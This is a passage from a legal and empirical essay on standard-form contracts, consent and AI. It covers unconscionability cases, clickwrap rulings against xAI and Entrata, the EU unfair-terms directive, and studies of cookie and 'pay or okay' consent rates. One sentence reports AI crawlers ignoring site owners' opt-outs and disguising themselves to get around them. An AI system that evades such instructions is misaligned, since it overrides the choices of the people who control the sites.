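The DMA might still require consent for combining user data to train AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing counts this among the issues that the draft guidelines directly affect. A court in Cologne took a narrower view in May 2025, when it refused a consumer group's request to stop Meta's training. It thought that putting Facebook and Instagram posts into one training set didn't combine data about any particular person. If the Commission disagrees, gatekeepers that train this way will have to ask for consent first and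 keep serving people who say no.

### Rules that changed little

South Korean companies kept requiring people's consent long after the law barred them from refusing service to those who withheld it. Asia Business Daily traces "mandatory consent" to 1999, when online businesses first had to obtain users' consent to provide a service. In February 2023 the regulator found that Meta had refused service to people who wouldn't share their activity on other companies' sites and apps. It fined Meta 6.6 million won, or about $5,000.

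Since the Korean regulator changed its approach in September 2024, companies can collect the data needed for a contract without asking for consent, but they must give people a real choice about anything else. This is more honest, because people no longer have to "agree" to something they can't refuse. It also makes the definition of the contract more important, since that determines which data companies can collect without consent.

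Canada's federal commissioner can investigate a company that breaks principle 4.3.3 but can't fine it. Maryland's rule is too new to judge, because it has applied to companies' processing only since April 2026.

Slow courts delayed Germany's strong 2019 order against Facebook. According to the Bundeskartellamt's *Proceedings against Meta/Facebook*, a court suspended the authority's order within months. The Federal Court of Justice reversed the suspension in June 2020, and in March 2021 a court in Düsseldorf referred the case to the CJEU, which answered in July 2023. Meta dropped its appeal in October 2024, more than five years after the order.

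Private claims may eventually cost Meta more than regulators have. Law360's *Meta Fails To Cut Novel Damages From Facebook Data Claim* reports that in July 2026 Meta lost an appeal in a competition case, which leaves millions of Facebook users free to seek "user damages" for the use of their data. These damages are usually based on what a company would have had to pay for permission, so users may not have to prove they lost money.

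The Commission gave Meta a small fine, but it could also have imposed further penalties for every day that Meta failed to comply. BEUC attributes the changes Meta made in June 2025 and January 2026 to that threat. Meta offered the current choice two and a half years after the CJEU said that users must be able to refuse consent and keep using the service.

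## Can contract law strike down compulsory AI terms?

Anti-tying rules protect personal data, so they don't help a tenant who has no privacy complaint and just wants to talk to a person about the boiler. Under contract law, a judge can refuse to enforce any term in a company's standard conditions if it is unfair enough, whether or not it involves personal data. That could include a term that leaves tenants with only an AI agent to deal with. Judges have used this power mostly against terms about lawsuits, such as where a customer can sue, and hardly ever against terms about how a company delivers its service.

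### Where the doctrine comes from

In 1943 the law professor Friedrich Kessler argued that freedom of contract assumes two people bargaining, but a large company writes one form for all its customers. A customer who needs the product often can't get better terms elsewhere, because the seller has a monopoly or its competitors use the same clauses. Kessler thought this let companies write private law for everybody who dealt with them. He also criticised judges for protecting customers while claiming to apply the ordinary rules, which left the law full of contradictions.

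In *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors* (1960), the Supreme Court of New Jersey openly refused to enforce a carmaker's disclaimer. Claus Henningsen had bought a new Plymouth for his wife, and ten days after delivery the steering failed and she hit a wall. In fine print on the back of the order form, the manufacturer promised to replace defective parts and disclaimed all other liability. Henningsen couldn't have avoided the disclaimer by choosing another make, because the large American carmakers all used a warranty that their trade association had drafted. A tenant would be in much the same position in a city where AI ran every building.

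The best-known American case on unconscionability is the D.C. Circuit's *Ora Lee Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture Company* (1965). Williams, who was raising seven children on $218 a month from the government, bought household goods on instalments from a store in Washington. The store spread each payment across everything she had bought there, so she owned nothing outright until she had paid for all of it. In April 1962, when she owed $164, the store sold her a stereo for $514.95. She soon defaulted, and the store tried to repossess everything she had bought since December 1957.

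The lower court condemned the store's conduct but thought it had no power to help. The appeals court disagreed. It defined unconscionability as the absence of meaningful choice together with terms that unreasonably favour the other side. Gross inequality of bargaining power or fine print can take away meaningful choice. To judge the terms, the court asked whether they were extreme by "the mores and business practices of the time and place". It sent the case back because the trial court had made no findings on these points. Judge Danaher dissented. He thought that Williams seemed to have known exactly where she stood, and that stores that take risks on poor customers have to set prices to cover those risks.

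In 1967 Arthur Leff, another law professor, gave the two halves of this test their modern names, procedural unconscionability for the bargaining and substantive unconscionability for the terms. Leff was attacking the version of the doctrine in the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute for American commercial law. He thought that version was so vague that judges could strike down a contract without explaining what was wrong with it.

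Rakoff (1995), in *Contracts of Adhesion*, first published in 1983, explained standard forms partly by how large firms are organised. A branch employee can't rewrite the lease, and head office doesn't want them to. Rakoff proposed that courts normally enforce the few visible terms, which customers actually compare, such as the price. They would presume that the many terms customers never look at are unenforceable, and apply the ordinary law instead unless the company could justify its clause. This would work well against a training clause on page 14 of a lease, but it would do little against "AI-managed letting" printed across the top, because a company can make a term visible just by advertising it.

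### California's sliding scale

California courts decide many more unconscionability cases than other states' courts, according to *Sliding Scales of Justice?*, a study in the *California Law Review*. The leading decision is the California Supreme Court's *Armendariz v. Foundation Health Psychcare Services, Inc.* (2000). Two employees had agreed, as a condition of their jobs, to take any claim of wrongful termination to private arbitration, where they could recover only lost wages. The employer did not promise to arbitrate its claims against them.

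The court first found that the contract was plainly one of adhesion. It then required the employees to show some unfairness in both the bargaining (procedural) and the terms themselves (substantive). The harsher the term, the less unfairness in the bargaining they had to show, and vice versa. A company can defend a one-sided term by proving a genuine commercial need for it. This employer couldn't, and the court threw out the whole arbitration agreement.

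Tenants can probably rely on the *Armendariz* test. Courts have extended it to any imbalance of power like that between employer and employee, according to Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), a guide for employers.

In *OTO, L.L.C. v. Kho* (2019), a car dealer sent someone to a mechanic's workstation with a dense arbitration agreement and waited while he signed it. The California Supreme Court found the bargaining so unfair that it ruled for the mechanic, even though the terms themselves weren't especially harsh. But in February 2026, the same court held six to one in *Fuentes v. Empire Nissan* that a term isn't unenforceable just because it is almost unreadable. Konnath (2026), in *Calif. Justices Revive 'Unreadable' Arbitration Agreement Suit*, reports that judges must instead look more closely at what such a term does. At the Lectern's *Supreme Court says an illegible contract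 term might not defeat arbitrability* (2026) adds that the justices left the trial court to decide whether the worker, who had sued a car dealership over her dismissal, must go to arbitration.

Courts have disagreed about whether a contract can be unfair to customers who could have gone elsewhere. In *Dean Witter Reynolds v. Superior Court* (1989), a California appeal court rejected a customer's challenge to a $50 fee for closing a retirement account because other firms offered similar accounts without the fee. In *Gatton v. T-Mobile* (2007), another California appeal court held that a take-it-or-leave-it contract is always at least slightly unfair in how it is made, even when customers could choose a rival phone company. If a term is harsh enough, a court can strike it down on the basis of that slight unfairness.

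Under either approach, tenants have a stronger complaint about the bargaining if no landlord nearby has staff. European necessity law works the other way, because a practice that everybody adopts can become what ordinary users expect. In contract law, widespread adoption also helps providers somewhat on the substantive side. If every landlord uses an AI agent, a tenant will struggle to call it extreme by the business practices of the time and place.

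### Arbitration comes first

Before a judge can consider an AI term, the customer usually has to get past an arbitration clause. Vincent and Liza Concepcion sued AT&T over $30.22 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. They wanted to bring a class action, but their contract allowed only individual arbitration. At the time, California courts treated most such bans as unconscionable when the sums were small. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held 5–4 that federal arbitration law overrode California's rule. Justice Breyer asked in dissent what rational lawyer would take a case for the possible fees from a $30.22 claim.

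A complaint about a chatbot will often be worth less than $30.22. Judges can still strike down a particular arbitration clause, but they can't ban a whole category of them. Fisher Phillips' *Recent California Court Decision Is a Reminder* describes the *Rios* case of October 2025, in which a federal judge in California found an arbitration clause used by the tax-preparation company HRB Digital unfair both procedurally and substantively. The judge did so even though the customers didn't deny that they had clicked to accept the company's terms.

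According to DLA Piper (2026), a California law in force since January 2026 also limits dispute clauses to the transaction that the consumer agreed to. Disney had tried to send a man's lawsuit over events at a restaurant to arbitration because he had once taken a free trial of Disney+, though it later withdrew the motion. Under the California law, the letting company couldn't use the terms of its broadband add-on to keep a dispute about repairs out of court.

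### Did the user agree at all?

A customer doesn't need to prove that a term is unfair if they never agreed to it. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people had downloaded free software by clicking a button, and would have had to scroll further down the page to see any mention of the licence terms. A federal appeal court in New York held that they hadn't accepted the terms.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, developed this into a two-part test in *Berman v. Freedom Financial Network* (2022) and applied it strictly in *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025). If a user hasn't actually seen the terms, the site must have given reasonably conspicuous notice of them, and the user must have done something that clearly showed agreement. Terms that users have to tick a box to accept nearly always pass, while terms that a site treats users as accepting just by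 visiting usually fail. Many sites use an approach in between, which lawyers call a sign-in wrap, and put a line such as "By continuing, you agree to our Terms" near a button.

The terms for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, have failed this test twice. Austin Skaggs sued in California, alleging that xAI had passed on private conversations to other companies. xAI tried to move the case to Texas, as its terms required, but the judge refused in August 2026. According to PPC Land's *xAI loses Texas venue bid as court finds Grok terms too faint*, the notice of the terms was in grey type at the bottom of a black screen, below four sign-up buttons and the line "Already have an account? Sign in". The judge reasoned that new users would stop reading at that line because it didn't apply to them. However, she thought that someone who opened an account and told Grok about their health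 and finances should have expected some terms.

In October, a second judge adopted her reasoning in a subscription case. Devin Rose says that xAI renewed his $30-a-month plan without making the renewal clear, and that he couldn't cancel it. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Force SuperGrok Arbitration* (2026) explains that the judge kept the case in court because Rose had picked "Sign up with email", the second of the four buttons, and had no reason to read further.

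Other users have lost on similar facts. In *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings*, the plaintiff admitted seeing xAI's terms, and a New York judge enforced them. The National Law Review reports that in *Garcia v. Roblox* (2026) a California court sent parents to arbitration over the collection of their children's data, because Roblox had clearly told users that clicking "Sign Up" or "Continue" meant accepting its terms.

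These rulings can make a large difference to damages. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Are Your Terms of Use Enforceable?* discusses a class action against OpenAI under a California law that allows $5,000 per violation. The plaintiff estimates that the class includes millions of ChatGPT users. If OpenAI's arbitration clause binds them, most will never bring a claim.

Defects in how a contract was formed matter much less for refusal, because a company can fix them quickly. Goldman, in *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed*, calls the necessary changes trivially easy. Once xAI adds a tick box, the next user still has to accept all the same terms and is bound by them. A user who never agreed to the terms may also have no contract that entitles them to the service.

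### When a company adds the AI later

Most people now encounter AI in a product they already had, so it wasn't in the terms they accepted. Companies generally deal with this by reserving the right to change the terms. In August 2026, a US appeals court ruled on such a clause in a case about software for tenants.

Kaitlyn Trimble paid the rent on her Maryland flat through an online portal run by a software company, Entrata, which charged her a "convenience fee" each time. By her account she paid six fees, totalling $43.55. She sued on behalf of other tenants, claiming that Entrata was collecting debts without a licence, and Entrata demanded arbitration. In *Kaitlyn Trimble v. Entrata, Inc* (2026), two of the three Fourth Circuit judges rejected that demand. Under Entrata's terms, tenants accepted the current version whenever they visited the portal, and Entrata posted any notice of changes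 there, so a tenant couldn't find out about a change without accepting it.

Entrata answered that Trimble could have stayed off the website and paid by cheque. The majority said that her choice to visit the portal to pay rent was "no choice at all". But the judges reasoned that a promise to arbitrate is worthless if the company can withdraw it whenever it likes, so Trimble had received nothing in return for her own promise. They didn't rely on unconscionability. The Fourth Circuit had reached the same result over a credit card agreement in *Tiffany Johnson v. Continental Finance Company, LLC* (2025).

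Judge Rushing dissented in *Trimble*, reasoning that each version of the terms continued to govern the visits made under it and that no change took effect until the tenant chose to return. An Arizona court had upheld the same terms in 2020. Rushing also wrote the majority opinion in another Fourth Circuit case, *Meadows v. Cebridge Acquisition*. According to South Carolina Lawyers Weekly (2025), the court enforced a 2021 arbitration agreement in that case because it had replaced every earlier version. KQED quotes Goldman as calling courts "inconsistent" on whether updated terms bind existing users.

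The reasoning in *Trimble* would threaten any letting company that can rewrite its promises at will, but it removes only the clause that the company's discretion has made empty. Entrata can keep its portal and fee unless Trimble wins the rest of her case, and it could avoid the problem in future by having tenants click to accept the current terms each time they pay.

Users have had little success challenging the change itself in cases against Google. In *Thele v. Google* (July 2026), users complained that Google had switched on Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet by default, having previously asked them to opt in. Their claims were about privacy, not contract. Wen, a New York litigator, explains that the judge dismissed the claims because the users alleged what Gemini could have read, not what it did read. They also couldn't get an injunction, since they could remove any future risk by turning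 the feature off. The judge let them try again, according to MLex's *Claims against Google over Gemini AI privacy dismissed by US judge* (2026). So a company can protect itself from this kind of lawsuit by providing an off switch, even if using it also turns off spellchecking.

Google also won a case over its decision in 2022 to end a free edition of Google Apps that it had provided to some users since 2006. Cooley's *Google Secures Summary Judgment in Apps Class Action* (2026), an announcement by Google's lawyers, reports that a federal judge in California found that the contract allowed this and that it wasn't unfair under the state's competition law. On that reasoning, a company in California could probably withdraw an AI-free plan if its terms let it end the plan and it hadn't promised to keep it.

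European consumers have better protection for digital products under Article 19 of the EU's 2019 directive on digital content. A company that changes a service beyond what is needed to keep it working properly must have a valid reason in the contract, charge nothing extra for the change and tell its customers. If the change makes the service noticeably worse for a customer, they can cancel unless the company lets them keep the unchanged version at no extra cost. The directive doesn't require companies to keep a version without AI, but it gives them a reason to.

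### Services that people can't do without

Courts are more willing to intervene when people need the service. Before a University of California hospital in Los Angeles would admit him, Hugo Tunkl had to sign a release giving up his right to sue for negligence. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), the California Supreme Court struck down the release. Among other things, it considered whether the service was a practical necessity, whether the provider offered it to the public generally, whether it used a standard contract, and whether customers could pay a reasonable extra fee to keep their right to sue. In *Henrioulle v. Marin Ventures* (1978), the court applied *Tunkl* to a residential lease and struck down a clause that would have excused the landlord from liability for a tenant's fall on the stairs.

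The Supreme Court of Canada has extended similar reasoning to digital platforms. Deborah Douez sued Facebook in British Columbia for using her name and picture in advertisements, and Facebook relied on a term that sent all disputes to California. In *Douez v. Facebook* (2017), the court refused by four votes to three to enforce the term. Three of the majority judges stressed that Facebook had few comparable alternatives and that privacy was at stake. Justice Abella, the fourth, also thought the term was unconscionable.

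David Heller, the plaintiff in *Uber v. Heller* (2020), delivered food in Toronto for Uber. Its terms required him to arbitrate disputes in the Netherlands and pay about US$14,500 to start, which was most of his annual income. The majority of the Supreme Court of Canada held that a contract is unconscionable if unequal bargaining power leads to an improvident bargain, even if the stronger side didn't knowingly take advantage. This helps people challenge AI terms, since a company that copies its conditions from a software vendor may never have thought about them.

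Tunkl's heirs, Douez and Heller all won the right to bring a claim in a suitable court, but none of them asked for the service in a different form. A patient who wanted another doctor, or a driver who wanted a human dispatcher, would have had to rely on some other law.

### What a judge can't order

Under California's Civil Code § 1670.5, which *Armendariz* quotes, a judge who finds a term unconscionable can refuse to enforce the whole contract, enforce it without the term, or limit how the term applies. The statute doesn't list ordering the company to offer something new. If the judge refused to enforce a whole lease, the tenant would lose it despite winning the case.

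The outcome for the customer therefore depends on what the law provides once the term is struck out. If a judge strikes out a clause that excuses a company from negligence, the ordinary law of negligence applies, which is what the customer wanted. But striking out a clause that requires tenants to use an AI agent doesn't give them a right to deal with a person, because no general rule of contract law requires a landlord to employ someone to answer the telephone. A tenant has a stronger case if their lease promised a staffed office. Closing the office would then be a breach, but the usual remedy is money, and courts are reluctant to order a business to keep running an operation.

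A German ruling on Snapchat's chatbot, My AI, shows the same limit under consumer and data protection law. The Landgericht Köln's *33 O 120/24* (2026), in a case brought by Germany's federation of consumer organisations, forbids Snap from using what people tell My AI for advertising without a legal basis, and from collecting consent through pre-ticked boxes. Snap faces penalties of up to €250,000 for each breach. Föhlisch, in *LG Köln*, adds that the company needs explicit consent for sensitive information, even when users volunteer it. Hesse (2026), in *Landgericht Köln*, notes that the judgment isn't final. If it stands, it will stop a secondary use of Snapchat users' data without any of them having to sue, but My AI will still be in the app. The federation hadn't asked the court to remove it.

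Two other recent decisions on AI products followed the same pattern. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that ChatGPT users avoided arbitration against Microsoft and then lost their antitrust claim. Law360's *Anthropic Can't Ditch Ad Fight Over Claude Usage Rates* reports that in November 2026 subscribers to Anthropic's Claude were allowed to proceed with a case about usage limits because the advertising was plausibly misleading. Like the Copilot dispute in Australia, that case is about whether the company described its product honestly. No published ruling seems to have struck down a term because it made a customer deal with an AI.

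### Can a court review the service itself?

The EU's Unfair Terms Directive of 1993 protects consumers from standard terms that, contrary to good faith, create a significant imbalance to the consumer's detriment. Unfair terms don't bind the consumer, and the rest of the contract continues if it can work without them. Californian judges can soften an unfair term, but since *Banco Español de Crédito* (2012), judges in the EU generally have to disregard it, because otherwise companies could write the harshest version and lose nothing by it.

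But Article 4(2) contains a large exception. If a term is in plain, intelligible language, a judge can't review the fairness of the contract's "main subject matter" or whether the price is right for what the customer gets. The reasoning is that customers notice and compare these things when they choose, so competition should keep them fair. This resembles Rakoff's distinction between visible and invisible terms.

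The exception gives companies a reason to move terms into the definition of the service. British banks did something similar with overdraft charges in *Office of Fair Trading v. Abbey National* (2009). The charges brought in about a third of the banks' current-account revenue, and the UK Supreme Court treated them as part of the price customers paid for the whole package. The regulator therefore couldn't challenge them as poor value, even though most customers never expected to pay them.

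The EU's Court of Justice has been stricter. In *Kásler* (2014), a case about a Hungarian mortgage in Swiss francs, it held that the main subject matter covers only the essential obligations that characterise a contract, and that national judges must read the exception narrowly. The term must also be plain enough for consumers to work out what it will cost them. Under that test, "AI-managed letting" probably isn't the main subject matter of a lease. The essential obligations are to provide a home and to pay rent, so a judge could review the terms about the agent. A chatbot subscription is different because the AI is what the customer is paying for. Copilot lies in between. Microsoft argues that it is just part of an evolving Office, which is the kind of argument that would bring it within the exception. Countries can also remove the exception altogether, because the directive sets only a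 minimum level of protection.

California has no equivalent exception. In *De La Torre v. CashCall* (2018), borrowers challenged loans of $2,600 at interest rates of 96% or more. State law capped interest only on loans under $2,500, and CashCall argued that it was therefore free to set the rate. The state's Supreme Court unanimously held that a judge can find an interest rate unconscionable even though the legislature set no limit, but it urged caution because lending to risky borrowers costs more.

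So a Californian company can't escape review by defining its service, but judges may have little to offer the customer. A judge who finds an interest rate too high can reduce it or refund the excess, and could treat an extra charge for AI the same way. If the complaint is that a machine provides the service, there is no number to reduce. A Californian judge can therefore ask whether the service is fair, which the European exception prevents, but can do little if it isn't.

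### Three terms of the letting company

Suppose the invented letting company puts three terms in its leases: tenants can contact the company only through the agent, the company can use their conversations for training, and tenants bear the cost of the agent's errors. The table shows a rough score from 0 to 5 for each term on each part of the Californian test, though judges don't use numbers.

| Term | Procedural unfairness | Substantive unfairness | Likely ruling | What the tenant gains |
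|---|---|---|---|---|
| No human channel | 3 | 2, or 4 if a failed report costs the tenant their rights | The judge enforces it in part | Letters and emails count as notice, but nobody has to answer the telephone |
| Training on conversations | 4 | 2 to 3 | Uncertain | The company can't use the lease as proof of consent |
| Tenant pays for the agent's errors | 4 | 5 | The judge strikes it out | The company answers for its agent |

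All three terms start with a procedural score of about 3, because the company wrote the lease, applicants can't negotiate and people need somewhere to live. The score would be lower in a city with plenty of staffed buildings. The training and liability terms score higher because they are in the small print, while "AI-managed letting" is at the top of the first page.

The ban on human contact isn't very harsh as long as the AI agent gets the boiler fixed. The company can also claim a commercial need, since it saves wages and may charge less rent. The ban becomes harsh if the company accepts a report only if the agent has logged it, and the agent misunderstands the tenant. California landlords have to keep homes habitable whatever the lease provides, but a tenant usually has to tell them about the problem first. A judge could limit the term so that a letter to the owner is enough notice, which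 would help a family without heating but not someone who would just rather talk to a person.

Training does tenants little measurable harm, though conversations about late rent often include illness, divorce and debt. The high degree of procedural unfairness might make up for the weak evidence of harm. If the judge strikes out the term, the company loses its evidence that tenants consented. This matters only where another law makes consent relevant, as California's wiretapping law can if an outside vendor's AI records the conversations for its own use. With $5,000 at stake per violation, the company would have a strong reason to ask for consent properly or stop. Tenants would still have to show that the company had used their messages, which the plaintiffs in *Thele* failed to do.

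The liability term is the easiest to defeat. Tenants don't choose the agent and can't supervise or correct it. Housing is also a practical necessity, so *Tunkl* and *Henrioulle* would count heavily against the company. If a court struck down the term, the company would be responsible for what its agent tells people, as Air Canada was in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a discount after his flight. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him about C$650 plus interest and fees. Laura Mack, the tenant whose landlord disowned its AI's offer of more time to pay, could make a similar argument in North Carolina, although her landlord says a court had already ordered the eviction.

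### The defence of standard terms

Standard terms save money. A landlord with 4,000 flats can't negotiate 4,000 leases, and tenants would pay for the lawyers if it tried. Economists also argue, as Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde did in 1979, that not everybody has to read the terms. If enough customers compare them, companies that write harsh terms lose business, so even customers who never looked get better ones. If judges strike out terms that save landlords money, rents may rise for tenants who were happy with the AI. Judge Danaher had a similar worry about credit for poor families.

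The cost argument is sound, but it justifies using a standard form, not any particular clause in it. A form that promises a telephone number costs no more to print than one that doesn't, though the company then has to pay somebody to answer. The competition argument depends on customers noticing the terms. Macneil (1984) doubted that consumers read long documents and thought that nobody could honestly say they ought to. Competition should work better on conspicuous terms, so a ban on human contact may drive away some applicants, while a training clause probably won't.

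Lucian Bebchuk and Richard Posner offered a subtler defence of harsh terms in 2006. A company may write them to protect itself from dishonest customers but not enforce them against others, because it wants to keep its reputation. A hotel that charges for late checkout, for example, will often let a polite guest stay until one o'clock. On this view, companies treat people better than their contracts suggest.

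That defence depends on employees who can use their discretion. The letting company has replaced those employees with an agent that will follow the harsh terms every time unless the company has told it when to make exceptions. Mack's landlord had an agent that did make an exception, but when she relied on it, the landlord treated it as a mistake.

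## What do people choose when consent is the price of access?

Economists who defend standard terms argue that a small group of careful customers keeps the terms fair for everybody. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, looked for such customers by tracking 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

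Making terms easier to find doesn't seem to help much. Marotta-Wurgler's *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* also used browsing data and found that displaying a software licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. Shoppers who did read one were just as likely to buy the software when the terms were one-sided. That may be sensible for a cheap program they could delete. Tenants have more to lose from a bad lease, so they might read more carefully.

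### Agreeing to hand over a kidney

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2016) asked 543 undergraduates to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Of these students, 74% joined without opening the privacy policy, which would have taken about half an hour to read. All the students saw the terms of service, which they spent an average of 51 seconds on, and 93% accepted them. The terms required users to hand over their first-born child as payment and included a clause about sharing their data with employers and the US National Security Agency, but 98% of the students missed both.

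In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022) repeated their experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, who are more likely than younger people to say that they read privacy policies. The results were much the same. 78% skipped the privacy policy, and 83% accepted terms that required them to give up a kidney within six months and pay for the surgery. When the researchers asked participants about their concerns, four people mentioned the kidney.

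Participants had little reason to be careful. They believed they were reviewing a website before its launch and could delete the account afterwards, and no court would enforce the kidney clause. Some may have noticed it and not bothered to comment. Still, the repeat study gives reason not to rely on what people say about themselves, because only 48% said they often or sometimes agree without reading. The 83 participants who rejected the terms had also spent no longer on them than those who accepted, which casts doubt on the idea that people who refuse have thought harder about it.

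The experiment can't show why so many people accepted, because everyone faced the same choice. To find out, researchers have to vary what it takes to refuse.

### One more click

Websites in the EU generally need consent before they track visitors, and most ask for it with a cookie notice. *(Un)informed Consent* (Utz, Degeling and colleagues, 2019) tested different notices on 82,890 visitors to a German e-commerce site, who didn't know at first that they were in an experiment. One notice let visitors tick boxes to allow different categories of cookies. Among those who answered, 0.16% allowed every category when the boxes started empty, compared with 84% when the boxes were already ticked.

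Cookiebot, a company that sells consent notices, gave the researchers about three million records from 2,000 other websites, which showed a similar gap: 5.6% of visitors consented when the boxes started unticked, against 99% when they started ticked. Neither percentage can be what people really want, since both depend on how the boxes were set. Most visitors seem to have pressed whatever removed the notice. In a follow-up survey, 44 of the 61 people who had clicked on the notice said they did so because it annoyed them.

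EU law forbids pre-ticked consent boxes, but a website can also hide the button for refusing. For *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues gave 40 people in the United States a browser extension that added consent notices to the websites they normally visited. Moving "reject all" off the first page of the notice raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points, even though participants could still refuse on the next page. The sample was small, and most participants were young, educated and on a university mailing list. The researchers argue that such people should cope with consent notices better than most, so the effect on the general public could be larger.

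Afterwards, the researchers showed each of the 40 participants a chart of their own answers. Twenty-five said the answers didn't fully match what they wanted, and they most often blamed the design. One had accepted because "I didn't want to risk the website not working after that".

In September 2019, Nouwens and colleagues checked 680 popular British websites and found that only 11.8% asked for explicit consent, made refusing as easy as accepting and left optional boxes unticked. Enforcement since then has raised compliance only a little. In 2025, 15% of about 254,000 websites in 31 countries were minimally compliant in automated checks, and the most common fault was still the lack of a reject option.

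### Paying to refuse

Many European news sites make readers choose between accepting tracking, paying and leaving. The Austrian newspaper Der Standard was the first prominent one, in 2018, five years before Meta. *Paying for Privacy* (Müller-Tribbensee, Miller and Skiera, 2024) analysed 17 months of browsing records from one of Germany's ten biggest national news sites. The site charged about €4.25 a month before tax to read without tracking or advertising. By the end, 99.06% of the readers who had made a choice accepted tracking and 0.94% paid. The researchers had public funding, but the publisher supplied the data and stayed anonymous, so outsiders can't easily check the figures.

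noyb puts the number of payers lower. In a submission to Britain's privacy regulator, noyb (2024) said that they make up less than 0.1% of users. noyb's *Pay or Okay Report* (2025) gives a range of 99% to 99.9% for consent, taken from industry papers, and by December noyb's *'Pay or Okay' study* (2025) was using only the higher number. The gap sounds trivial, but it means ten times as many payers at one end as at the other. noyb campaigns against this model and has a reason to prefer 99.9%, since near-universal consent looks less like a free choice.

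noyb contrasts these rates with studies in which between 0.16% and 7% of participants accepted tracking. The lower figure matches the result that Utz and colleagues got with empty boxes, where refusing was the default, and 84% accepted on the same site when the boxes were ticked. noyb is surely right that far fewer than 99% of readers want tracking. But 0.16% is a product of the design too.

The 99% also leaves out anyone who saw the choice and closed the page. To estimate how many did, Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues compared traffic at seven German news publishers in the six weeks before and after they introduced the model. They found no significant fall, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss of about 5%. They also had no data on how many people left after a single page. So some readers probably left, but far fewer than the roughly 20% who refuse tracking when refusing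 is free.

| What refusing took | Share who consented | Source and setting |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because the boxes were empty | 0.16% | Utz and colleagues, one German e-commerce site |
| Unticking the boxes | 84% | Utz and colleagues, the same site |
| A free refusal on an ordinary notice | About 80% | Earlier research cited by Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues |
| About €4.25 a month | 99% | Müller-Tribbensee and colleagues, one German news site |

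Only the two rows from the same site come from a controlled experiment. The other two compare different websites and years, and readers of a national newspaper may differ from other people. Even so, a jump from 80% to 99% is hard to explain unless most people who would refuse for free accept when refusing costs money.

The researchers estimate that a publisher earns 16.4% more when readers must accept tracking or pay than with an ordinary notice. They attribute the gain to tracking more readers, but by their own figures four-fifths of it comes from the 1% who pay. They assume that a publisher earns €0.24 from a tracked reader, €0.20 from an untracked one and €3.24 from one who pays. With a million readers, the extra tracking adds €7,600 and the 10,000 payers add €30,400. If only 0.1% paid, as noyb says, the publisher would earn less than 5% more.

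On the same assumptions, a publisher loses four cents when a reader refuses tracking but still sees ordinary ads. Readers who pay see no ads, so the publisher loses the full €0.24 in ad revenue, but these readers pay more than 13 times that. The EU's Court of Justice allowed an "appropriate fee" if necessary, and it is difficult to see how a loss of four cents makes a €3.24 fee necessary.

### Indifferent, resigned or out of options

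Some people accept because they don't mind, others because they would lose too much by refusing, and others because they are resigned, meaning that they would like to refuse but think it would make no difference. A company can read 99% acceptance as proof that people don't mind, but that figure can include all three groups.

Researchers can separate some of the reasons people accept by letting them refuse and still use the service. People who accepted only to keep the service will then start refusing. Indifferent people will go on accepting, but so will resigned people, who don't believe that the company will respect their answer. To tell those two groups apart, researchers would also have to ask people why they accept, or change whether they believe a refusal will be respected.

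Utz and colleagues showed survey participants a notice with a "Decline" button and asked what would happen if they clicked it. Of the 94 people who answered, 28 expected to lose access to the site, 17 thought parts of it would stop working, and 12 expected the site to behave as if they had accepted. Only four said they could carry on as normal. The respondents were volunteers and a tiny share of the site's visitors, so the proportions are rough. But nearly half expected declining to limit their access when it would not have. Researchers who let people refuse without losing access can't assume that people know this, and may mistake some people's caution for indifference.

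People who think refusing is pointless are sometimes right. Nouwens and colleagues cite research in which 7.7% of consent systems ignored the user's answer. AI companies' crawlers can also ignore website owners who tell them to stay away. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that some crawlers rarely check these instructions and others disguise themselves to get round them.

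In *I will never pay for this*, Morel, Karegar and Santos (2025) held four online focus groups with 14 people living in Europe and showed them mock-ups of a website that offered tracking or payment. One version cost about €2.67 a month and another €0.45. Most participants were reluctant to pay in any version, and no single feature, such as exclusive articles or one-click payment, persuaded them. Half of the participants earned less than €1,335 a month after tax, but €0.45 is a small sum even on that income, so affordability can't be the whole explanation.

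Many objected to the choice itself. Ten of the 14 participants gave reasons why it was unfair and eight gave reasons why it was fair, with some doing both. Thirteen thought the website made money whatever they chose, and one called the paid option "the illusion that we have a choice or something". Participants wanted a button to reject all tracking, or advertising based on the page instead of the reader. Morel and colleagues studied only 14 people and no real money was involved, so they can't say how common these views are. But they do show that someone who refuses to pay for privacy may still value it.

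A free option without tracking would test this directly. noyb commissioned a study of such an option and reports that users prefer it. Because noyb paid for the study and wants regulators to require the option, an independent replication would be useful.

### Opting out of AI

Researchers have studied cookie notices far more than AI settings, so any conclusion about AI has to draw on that research. The most useful finding is probably that defaults strongly affect what people choose. Training on users' data is often on by default, and users aren't prompted to decide. In the experiment by Nouwens and colleagues, participants opened a further page of options only 7% of the time, even with the notice in front of them. Presumably even fewer people would open a setting several menus deep.

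Meta's use of European data depends on such a procedure. Cole (October 2026) reported in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object* that under Meta's new terms, people in the EU and UK could object to some uses of their information for AI, "for now". A news site published instructions for objecting, which suggests that many people wouldn't have worked out how on their own. If few people object, Meta will learn little about what the rest want.

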